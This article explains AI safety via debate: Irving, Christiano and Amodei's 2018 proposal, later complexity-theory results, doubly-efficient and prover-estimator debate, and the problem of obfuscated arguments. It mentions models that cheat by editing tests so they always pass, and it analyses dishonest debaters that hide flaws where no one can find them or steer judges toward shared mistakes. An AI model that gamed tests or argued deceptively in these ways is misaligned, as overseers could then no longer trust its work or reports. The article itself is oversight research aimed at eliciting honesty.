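# Geoffrey Irving and the UK AI Security Institute's theory of training AI by debate

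## Debate as a way to train AI, and who developed the theory

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions correctly when no person can check the answers. Two AI models argue about a question, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in 2018. Since then Irving and colleagues, first at Google DeepMind and later at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, have tried to prove under what conditions models trained this way would learn to tell the truth.

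Debate is meant to address a difficulty with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. A program can supply the reward for a sum, or for a piece of code with good tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts such checkable rewards among the main drivers of recent progress, though models sometimes cheat by editing the tests so that they always pass. A long report on public policy, the example in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, has no tests. Readers who don't understand the underlying science can't tell a correct report from a persuasive one, and if they supply the rewards, training will favour persuasion. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for ways of giving accurate training feedback on work too hard or too long for people to judge unaided.

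### The 2018 game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game with five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing".
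5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

The model trains by self-play, the method behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero. It repeatedly debates a copy of itself and is adjusted based on the verdicts. Human judges would be too slow for millions of debates, so a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates.

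The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one path through it. But if both debaters are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can learn something about which of two Go masters plays better by watching one game between them.

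All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this is true is an empirical question to settle case by case.

### Training signal or judging aid

People use debate either as a *judging aid*, which informs a person making a decision but leaves the models unchanged, or as a *training signal*, where the verdict is used to change the models. Much of the experimental literature tests debate as a judging aid. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier experiments in which judges, human or AI, did better after hearing two opposed debaters than after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The 2018 paper's small experiment also measured the judge's performance. Two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, and its accuracy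 rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels.

Irving's programme uses debate as a training signal. After training, nobody has to run the debate, and the model simply states its answer at step 2 and stops. The method's success therefore depends on what the game taught the model to say at that step, and a gain in judges' accuracy with today's models is weak evidence of that. Irving draws an analogy with a Go program trained against one fixed, weak opponent, which learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to good players. A judge who does well against debaters that have never trained to fool that judge may be as vulnerable to such tricks as the weak Go opponent.

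Judging experiments still matter to training because the judge supplies the reward. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) complicates any plan to save money by replacing human judges with weaker models.

A theory of a training method needs to say where training ends up, and for a two-player game the natural candidate is an equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither debater can raise its own chance of winning by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays the same. If training settles, it should settle near such a point, since anywhere else at least one debater could still gain by changing strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that at every Nash equilibrium both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could, and that ordinary training would find these equilibria and stay there. This might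 not happen, because debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to defend honest answers once their opponents stop lying, and then lose to a debater that lies. Later theorists have also worked with a *dominant-strategy* equilibrium, a stronger condition under which each debater's strategy is best whatever the opponent does.

The programme's theorems mostly describe the equilibria of debate. Whether training reaches those equilibria is a separate problem, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

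### The judge as a limited verifier

Proving anything about debate requires a mathematical model of the human judge. The theory takes this model from the study of interactive proofs in computer science, where a *verifier* with little computing time questions a much stronger *prover* and decides whether to believe it. In debate, the verifier is the judge and two provers compete. From here on, Alice is the prover who proposes and defends an answer, and Bob is the prover who challenges it.

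A good protocol needs two guarantees. *Completeness* means an honest Alice defending a correct answer does well whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means an honest Bob can stop a wrong answer from earning reward. In a classical interactive proof, the verifier has to catch a lying prover alone. In debate, Bob does much of that work, so soundness is limited by his ability to do it.

The 2018 paper models the judge as a procedure H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H answers questions directly, it can solve only problems in the class P. If Alice may give H a solution x to check, the class becomes NP, where the answer to question q is yes when there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1. If Bob may then reply with y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1". Each further round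 adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Their two-line proof uses the fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" choices followed by an easy check. Alice makes the "there is" choices, Bob makes the "for every" choices, and the judge does the check.

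Counting primes shows how debate works. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits that half the same way, Bob points again, and after about n rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests for primality. With n = 100, the judge does some subtraction and one primality test to check an answer about roughly 10³⁰ numbers.

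Alice, however, had to know the total. The best algorithm the paper cites for computing it takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which for 400-bit numbers is 2²⁰⁰, far beyond any computer. The theorem allows this because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models don't. If the honest case for a true answer takes more computation than Alice has, the theorem offers no protection against a plausible lie that takes little computation to produce. Irving and colleagues said that the complexity results were only analogies and that they did not expect trainable models to solve all of PSPACE. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate started from giving the debaters realistic limits on computation.

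### Why the results have to survive an oracle

The theorem IP = PSPACE raises an objection to training two debaters. It shows that a polynomial-time verifier can already check answers to any problem in PSPACE by questioning only one prover, even a malicious one, so a second debater seems unnecessary.

Irving and Marshall answered in 2025 that the one-prover theorem fails when the verifier is a person. Its proof first turns logic into algebra, replacing "x and y" with the product xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at every other element of a large finite number system. The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the verifier tests each claim at a random point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the verifier almost always catches a false claim.

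This works only if the verifier can evaluate the original formula at those random points. Suppose one step of the formula requires a person to judge whether a paragraph is fair to its sources. A person can judge any actual paragraph, encoded as a string of zeros and ones. But the verifier also needs answers for inputs whose first "bit" is, for example, 5,203, and a person can't judge those because they don't correspond to any paragraph.

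Complexity theorists model the situation with an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but can't be opened and rewritten as a formula. A proof *relativises* if it stays valid when every party can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because with a randomly chosen oracle, the one-prover class is strictly smaller than PSPACE with probability one. The debate theorem does, because the judge evaluates the formula only on the choices that Alice and Bob actually made, and can ask the oracle whenever the formula calls it. Irving and Marshall conclude that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be useful for AI safety. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) treats this requirement as closely related to the formal study of scalability in oversight.

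They describe the requirement as a heuristic, which is accurate because people are not random functions and somebody may yet find a technique that exploits structure in human judgement. Other methods apply where a verifier stronger than a person is available. Meeting the requirement is also necessary but not sufficient. A single shared oracle represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machines' own intuition. Those limits caused the most stubborn problem in the field, *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

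### From OpenAI to AISI

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, when Christiano was already sketching ways to use language models to break reasoning into pieces. Irving later moved to DeepMind, where the doubly-efficient debate paper appeared in 2023. According to *Reflections on AISI*, Irving left DeepMind for AISI that December, started work in April 2024, and served as research director and then chief scientist.

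UK AISI's alignment team set out its plan in May 2025, starting from the view that no known technical method is reliable once AI passes human level. The team proposed to take a promising method, write a *safety case sketch* for it (a structured argument that a system is safe, showing which steps are still unproven), and turn the unproven steps into well-defined problems for specialists who had never worked on alignment. A complexity theorist, for example, could then prove a lemma without first mastering the whole field. Debate was the first worked example. The team's Jacob Pfau had already presented the approach that April in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025).

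The team limited the agenda to honesty, reasoning that many routes to large-scale harm involve deception and that honesty is comparatively easy to define. They looked for *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a system will meet its specification if training has enough good human data, time and network capacity. Such a proof normally allows a small error rate ε. Learning theory treats those errors as random, but a capable model with its own aims might choose where to make them. The team wrote that existing debate methods should not be expected to converge to honesty until somebody dealt with obfuscated arguments.

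The Alignment Project funded the outside specialists. The UK government announced the project on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It started with over £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million each, and its advisory board included Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs. A later grant of $7.5 million, described in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, helped bring the fund above £27 million. The fund covers far more than debate, including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

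### Resolution, and what Irving now thinks of debate

In May 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving AISI for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit. It launched as Sequent, but the founders renamed it Resolution two weeks later after learning that a friend's new company already had that name. Co-founders Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from AISI's alignment team, and the others came from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of neural network learning to alignment. Irving's list of posts includes the announcement of a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving.

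Debate has a smaller place at Resolution than it had in AISI's 2025 agenda. Resolution lists it as one of three methods under scalable oversight, which is one of five research areas. Its founders think no single approach is likely to succeed. They also wrote that debate is "useless" if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. Irving had made a similar point in an October 2025 keynote, published as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He said that debate supplies a training signal from a model's outputs without looking inside the model, and that a model might learn the intended behaviour too slowly or find a shortcut that generalises badly.

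Irving was franker still in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, saying "currently you absolutely cannot do that" about writing down a proof, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work. Irving said that obfuscated arguments had no good solution and threatened every form of scalable oversight, including debate. Models at the time also couldn't sustain the kind of exchange the theory describes, Irving said. Their accuracy fell after a couple of adversarial turns, whereas human debaters can trade points for hours. Irving's best guess at what would eventually work was a mixture of scalable oversight, a better understanding of how training unfolds, and research on the personas that models pick up from human text.

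Even so, Irving has not given up on alignment. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of the debate, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align superintelligent AI, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

It is less clear how much debate research continues at AISI. Irving keeps an advisory role there and invited senior researchers to apply for the vacant job in the farewell note, but named no successor for the debate work. When 80,000 Hours asked what AISI should do in the years before superintelligence, Irving talked about testing for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and advice to policymakers, but did not mention debate.

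## Doubly-efficient debate and its limits

The 2018 theorem put no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest model might have had to search through every possible solution to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest side. In its protocols, an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and it still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less computation. "Doubly efficient" refers to the efficiency of both the honest debater and the judge. The term comes from earlier research on how a customer can check work done by an untrusted computer.

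The motivating example for Brown-Cohen and colleagues is a model that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so somebody has to check every passage, but paying experts to read a whole contract for a single training label is far too expensive. The researchers wanted to show people a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

### Three costs

Their definition of a debate protocol has three costs:

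- **Debater time:** how many steps an honest debater needs.
- **Judge time:** how many steps the judge needs.
- **Oracle queries:** how many times the judge consults human judgement.

The protocol must also meet two guarantees against every possible opponent. Completeness requires that if the true answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, which is above one half. Soundness requires that if the true answer is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning to at most s, which is below one half. In a doubly-efficient protocol, debater time is polynomial in the length of the question, judge time is at most linear in it, and the number of queries grows more slowly than that length, or ideally stays constant.

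The debaters can consult the oracle too, but their queries stand for the model's own predictions of what a person would answer. Only the judge's queries take human time, because they go to a real person. Unlike the 2018 plan, the 2023 plan keeps the debate running after training, without any people. Users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't point out a flaw.

### One wrong step

Suppose a program M takes T steps. M can be a set of plain-English instructions, some of which require human judgement. Alice says M outputs "yes", and Bob disagrees.

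1. Alice writes out the whole computation, step by step.
2. Bob names one step that Alice got wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step, asking a person at most once. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

The proof is short. If the answer is yes, an honest Alice runs M and writes down each step, so any step that Bob names will pass. If the answer is no, a transcript that ends in yes must contain a false step, and an honest Bob can find it by running M himself and comparing. Refuting the lie therefore takes Bob no more work than doing the task. This proves the 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, for computations that fit this model.

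Theorem 5.3 in the paper bounds debater time by O(T log T), meaning at most some constant times T log T, and judge time by O(l log T), where l is the length of one query. The number of human queries is constant. The log T factors are bookkeeping, since naming one step out of a million takes about 20 bits.

The judge can be this quick because of *cross-examination*, which Beth Barnes and Christiano added to debate in 2020. The judge can read selected parts of the transcript, and every party can question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, this only requires rerunning the model without the earlier messages. Lying may be harder when the copies must give consistent answers. For debate without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a halving game like the one in the prime-counting example, and the judge has to read about log T snapshots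 of the program's entire memory.

### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether, say, a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with a random oracle, as if each query went to a randomly chosen person. Alice can no longer write down a single correct answer, so the protocol asks for a probability. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1.
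2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the numbers and drops any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge samples human opinion on that step. Alice wins if her stated probability is close to the sampled one; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit of the computation is the verdict. The draw combines a random number from each side, so it is uniformly random as long as either side chooses its number honestly and independently.

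The paper's example is a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher plans to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Alice carries out the plan and records the evidence for each step. Suppose she estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in one study and leaves it out, and Bob stops the debate there. The judge sends only that question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4. Human opinion defines the right answer in this model, so Bob can't win by showing that the study is sound if three quarters of people would call it flawed.

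Alice's probabilities will never be exact, and over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a large change in the verdict. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by less than K times δ. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in the conference version of the paper, illustrate this with a yes-or-no survey. Small errors barely affect the average answer, but one person's answer can change whether the number of yes answers is odd, so K is large for that question.

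Theorem 6.2 covers this noisy case, with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. When the answer is yes, M outputs yes with probability above 2/3. Alice's imprecision can lower this by up to 1/150, and sampling errors multiply what remains by 49/50 twice, leaving about 0.63, just above the required 3/5. Winning 60% of the time is enough to give honesty the higher expected reward in training. Repeating the debate and taking the majority gives a more dependable verdict on a single question, but at 60% it takes about 130 repetitions to be 99% sure.

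| Protocol | Debater time | Judge time | Human queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, with memory S | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Noisy judgement, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

Every T-step computation is K-Lipschitz for some K of about T, so the condition alone excludes nothing. But the judge asks roughly K² questions, while running M with real people takes at most T questions. Debate therefore saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T, and it saves the most when K stays constant.

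### What "constant" can hide

The constant may be very large even in the best case. The printed protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge draw 192 · d² · ln 100 samples when Bob stops the debate. With K = 1, d is 150 and the judge needs about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. With K = 10, it needs about two billion.

The cause is the narrow tolerance, since Alice loses if the sampled share differs from her probability by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600 when K = 1. In the caffeine example, the raters' share would have to fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. By comparison, an opinion poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With these constants, the worst-case saving begins only for computations that use human judgement more than 20 million times, which is far more than any meta-analysis does.

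These totals are calculated from the paper's figures, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to make the proof work, not to keep the numbers small. A more careful proof might need far fewer samples. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the different constants in a second version of the proof, written in the proof language Lean and checked by computer. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the notes that accompany the code, the Lean version counts only oracle queries as time and uses a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

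### The argument has to be written out

The larger problem is that Alice must write out the full argument in a form that people could check if they had the time. She must also do this in a further version, where she proposes the plan as well as carrying it out. The theorem for that version assumes the honest debaters are given a good plan, so the time needed to find one doesn't count towards debater time.

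A model may have no such argument to give. It might have learned shortcuts from its training data that reach the answer in a few steps, none of which a person could judge. In a companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that human judgement and the model's shortcuts are both computations, so on a standard assumption in computer science the human-checkable version should be at most polynomially longer. That can still be too long to check. If the length is squared, a million steps become a trillion. The obvious remedy is to expand only the parts that Bob disputes, but this leads to obfuscated arguments.

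The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. It allows for random disagreement between people, but not for mistakes that most people share. In slides for the 2024 conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed handling these shared mistakes as future work, since debaters could steer towards questions that judges systematically get wrong.

### How little a judge can read

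Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues returned to the judge's workload in February 2026 with *Debate is efficient with your time*. The paper defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly.

Their upper bound uses the same idea as the one-wrong-step protocol, with the computation written as a circuit of s simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log s bits (in base 2), then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of log s + 3 bits. For the lower bound, they observed that a judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach only about 2ᵏ different positions. If every one of the n bits in the question matters, the judge must therefore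 read at least log n bits. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits.

They also proved that problems whose query complexity is O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of the class that the 2018 debates can decide. So restricting the judge to a logarithmic number of bits doesn't reduce what debate can decide. They give a figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however hard the problem, but that is really the lower bound. If checking the original debate took a circuit of n³ gates, the upper bound would be 63 bits, which is still tiny.

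This is consistent with the "constant" number of queries in 2023, because that figure counted only questions to people, while this one includes the bits needed to read which step Bob chose. The 2026 theorem is less realistic, though, in that it again assumes all-powerful debaters and has no oracle for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound holds when debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is an opaque language model.

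### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi question whether training can produce the opponent that all these protocols need. They object that debate requires two models with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. The objection about equal abilities is weaker against the 2023 protocols, where an honest debater that can run M beats even an opponent with unlimited computing power. Truthfulness is the more serious worry, because if training leaves Bob unwilling to point out a false step, the judge never looks at it.

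A single prover can't replace debate in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the output depends on every oracle answer being correct, a judge without Bob's help has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore add a condition. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for such computations works like an audit:

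1. The prover runs the computation and commits to the full list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose later changes.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the program outputs yes when it receives those answers.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them against the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the judge misses all of them with probability at most e⁻², or about 14%. If fewer are false, they can't have changed the output. With ε at 1%, the judge asks 200 questions. That isn't directly comparable with the 20 million above, because here each question has one fixed answer and people don't disagree about it. The guarantee holds only against provers too weak to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues have other versions that hold against unlimited provers, but they need more rounds and sometimes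 more queries.

The second condition needs only one query, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that the judge can evaluate at a random point of a large number system. A database could meet this requirement, but a person could not, because people can judge only actual text.

Robustness is a plausible assumption for tasks like a meta-analysis, where one misjudged study among hundreds shouldn't change the conclusion. It fails for the contract that motivated the 2023 paper. If one bad clause in a thousand makes the contract unacceptable, ε must be below 1/1000, and the judge would need more than 2,000 spot checks to cover 1,000 clauses, whereas an honest Bob would point to the bad one. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, but a dishonest prover could concentrate all the false answers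 on the bad clause.

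## Prover-estimator debate and the problem of flaws nobody can find

In the 2023 protocol, an honest Bob can refute any lie because Alice has to write out her whole argument. *Recursive debate* is meant to avoid that work. Alice splits a claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks the one he thinks is wrong, and Alice then splits that one. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge, so they write down only one path through the argument.

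In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) give the example of a large change to a computer program. Alice writes the code, and Bob says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes a single step, which calls a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number.

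This works if Bob can tell which step to dispute. He could in the prime-counting game, because he could count the primes in each half himself. In an obfuscated argument, he can't tell which step to dispute.

### A lie that both debaters can see and neither can locate

Suppose Alice claims that a number x is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test, Miller–Rabin, to learn that she is wrong, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into q intervals and claims that x has no factor in any of them. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor x to identify it, and the security of widely used encryption depends on that being infeasible. So he guesses an interval, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until the judge checks a single number. That number almost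 certainly doesn't divide x, so Alice wins.

The pattern first appeared in debates between people. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which people debated physics questions, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string, before judges who knew less physics. The dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

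They also gave a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. She then defends each of them the same way. After 20 rounds there are about a million statements, one of which is false.

Bob can protest that something in the list must be wrong without being able to say what, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long and correct argument. Spot checks hardly help the judge, because every step of the honest argument passes and so does nearly every step of the obfuscated one. Honest arguments don't look much simpler either. Two of the honest physics arguments each had around 30 parts with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a part to favour the honest side. Barnes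 and Christiano concluded that recursive debate could be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a wrong conclusion would require many flaws.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

The 2025 protocol no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*, whose whole job is to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate with d rounds of splitting goes as follows:

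1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns a small starting reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ is a number fixed in advance.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
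3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in order, and each estimate can depend on how the earlier subclaims turned out.
4. The protocol draws an answer for every subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether those answers would make the current claim true (1) or false (0). It subtracts Bob's earlier probability for that claim. Alice gains the difference if she said "too low", and loses it if she said "too high".
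5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. The rewards in the next round are ρ times larger.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the draw.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. Together, steps 2 to 5 check whether what Bob said about a claim is consistent with what he now says about its parts.

Suppose Alice lies, and exactly one of her 100 subclaims is false, but neither debater can do better than guess which one. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. He can still be sure that they aren't all true, because his estimates are conditional, and he says that if the first 99 are true, the last must be false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low. She is right 99 times out of 100 and gains 0.01 of that round's stake each time, but she loses 0.99 the other time, so on average she earns nothing. Saying "too high" also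 earns her nothing on average, because it just swaps the gains and losses. If she hides the flaw again among 100 further subclaims, Bob's estimate will typically be off by only 1 in 10,000. With q subclaims per round, the error is typically 1/q after one round and 1/q² after two.

Alice's starting reward doesn't help her either. Bob knows that x is composite, so he gives "prime" a probability near zero, and the draw almost never matches her answer.

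### How sensitive an argument may be

The new rules make debate harder for an honest Alice, since Bob can now attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most δ in Bob's probability for each subclaim lead to an error of at most ρδ in his probability for the main claim. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

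Suppose a claim is true if most of the relevant studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn it, a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of the total) would have to be wrong. If each supporting study has a chance δ of being wrong, the chance that at least a quarter of them are wrong is at most 4δ. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single mistake among those 50 overturns it. Bob can give each of the 50 a probability δ of being wrong, with at most one wrong at a time. The main claim then fails with probability 50δ, so ρ is 50. By the same reasoning, a chain of q steps that must all be right has ρ = q.

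If Bob's probability for a claim is off by some amount e, at least one subclaim must be off by e/ρ or more. An honest Alice picks the worst one. The error may shrink by a factor of ρ, but the rewards grow by the same factor, so Bob can't reduce the penalty for his original lie by spreading it over the subclaims. Eventually he contradicts himself or a person contradicts him.

The drawback is that an error can shrink by a factor of ρ^d over d rounds. For a chain in which every step must hold, this factor is q^d, the number of end points in the whole argument tree, so debate saves no work compared with checking everything. Splitting the argument into fewer parts each round doesn't help. Halving a proof of T steps gives ρ = 2 in each round, but reaching a single step takes log₂ T rounds, so the total factor is 2^(log₂ T) = T.

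Mathematical proofs usually have this form, since one wrong step invalidates them. Conclusions that rest on many partly redundant sources, such as those of a meta-analysis, are much better suited to the protocol. This is odd for a method whose theory began with mathematical problems. But people need debate least for proofs, because a computer can check a proof once somebody has written it formally.

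The 2025 version of the paper proposed making other arguments stable by supporting every human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Three news reports, for example, may all repeat one press release. If the pieces of evidence share an error, the vote may give the wrong answer, so the technique depends on independence for safety as well as usefulness.

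### What the theorems guarantee

The July 2026 version of the paper has two main guarantees. The first, completeness, is that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can get an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful.

Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η. This Bob is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question, and he can consult a copy of Alice at each gate.

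Together these give a result about a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best against the other player's best reply, and the other player makes that reply. With Alice as leader, she answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly at every approximate equilibrium. Two of the bound's five parts cover questions where Alice doesn't know all the answers or her argument isn't stable, each of which may happen on a fraction ε of questions. One covers Bob's margin η, and two cover the equilibrium being only approximate.

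Soundness doesn't need stability, because the proof never relies on how the subclaims combine. It only needs Bob's probabilities to be *indistinguishable* from the truth for Alice, meaning that no test she could feasibly run would, on average, tell his estimates from the correct answers. If she can't tell where he is wrong, she can't gain by predicting his errors, however fragile or confusing her argument is. The drawback is that an honest Alice with a fragile argument loses a debate she deserved to win. The method therefore needs stability to be useful, but even without it the protocol discourages lying.

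The proof builds Bob by gradual correction. He starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his estimates from the truth, he adjusts them so that it no longer can. The number of corrections is limited, which keeps the final circuit small. But each correction uses the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the procedure "cannot be run". They proved that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

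The construction also requires q to be small, because Bob must represent a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers. With 10 subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion. With 99 studies it is about 10⁸⁹, so the bound is useless for a single vote among 99 studies, and Alice would have to spread them over several rounds. Adding rounds also raises the bound, because the 5ε result requires η to be as small as ε/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε at 1%, the factor 1/η² alone is about 170 billion. These are upper bounds, and a trained model might do far better, but the paper's description of Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's holds only if one treats q, ρ and d as small constants.

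Alice has to be the leader because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers, so hers must be fixed first. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best reply. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have since trained language models with the protocol.

The first preprint, from June 2025, contained an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who joined the paper as authors corrected it in the July 2026 version. The old definition put ρ below 1, so errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. It also limited Bob's error on each subclaim given the earlier answers, which excluded a Bob whose mistakes all come at once. The new definition includes this case. If Bob is wrong about enough subclaims together with probability δ, he is also wrong about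 the main claim with probability δ, so ρ can't be below 1 for any claim that depends on its parts. The correction also changed an honest Alice's guaranteed reward from about 1/n to an amount that depends on how sensitive her arguments are.

### Does this solve obfuscation?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the first version in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

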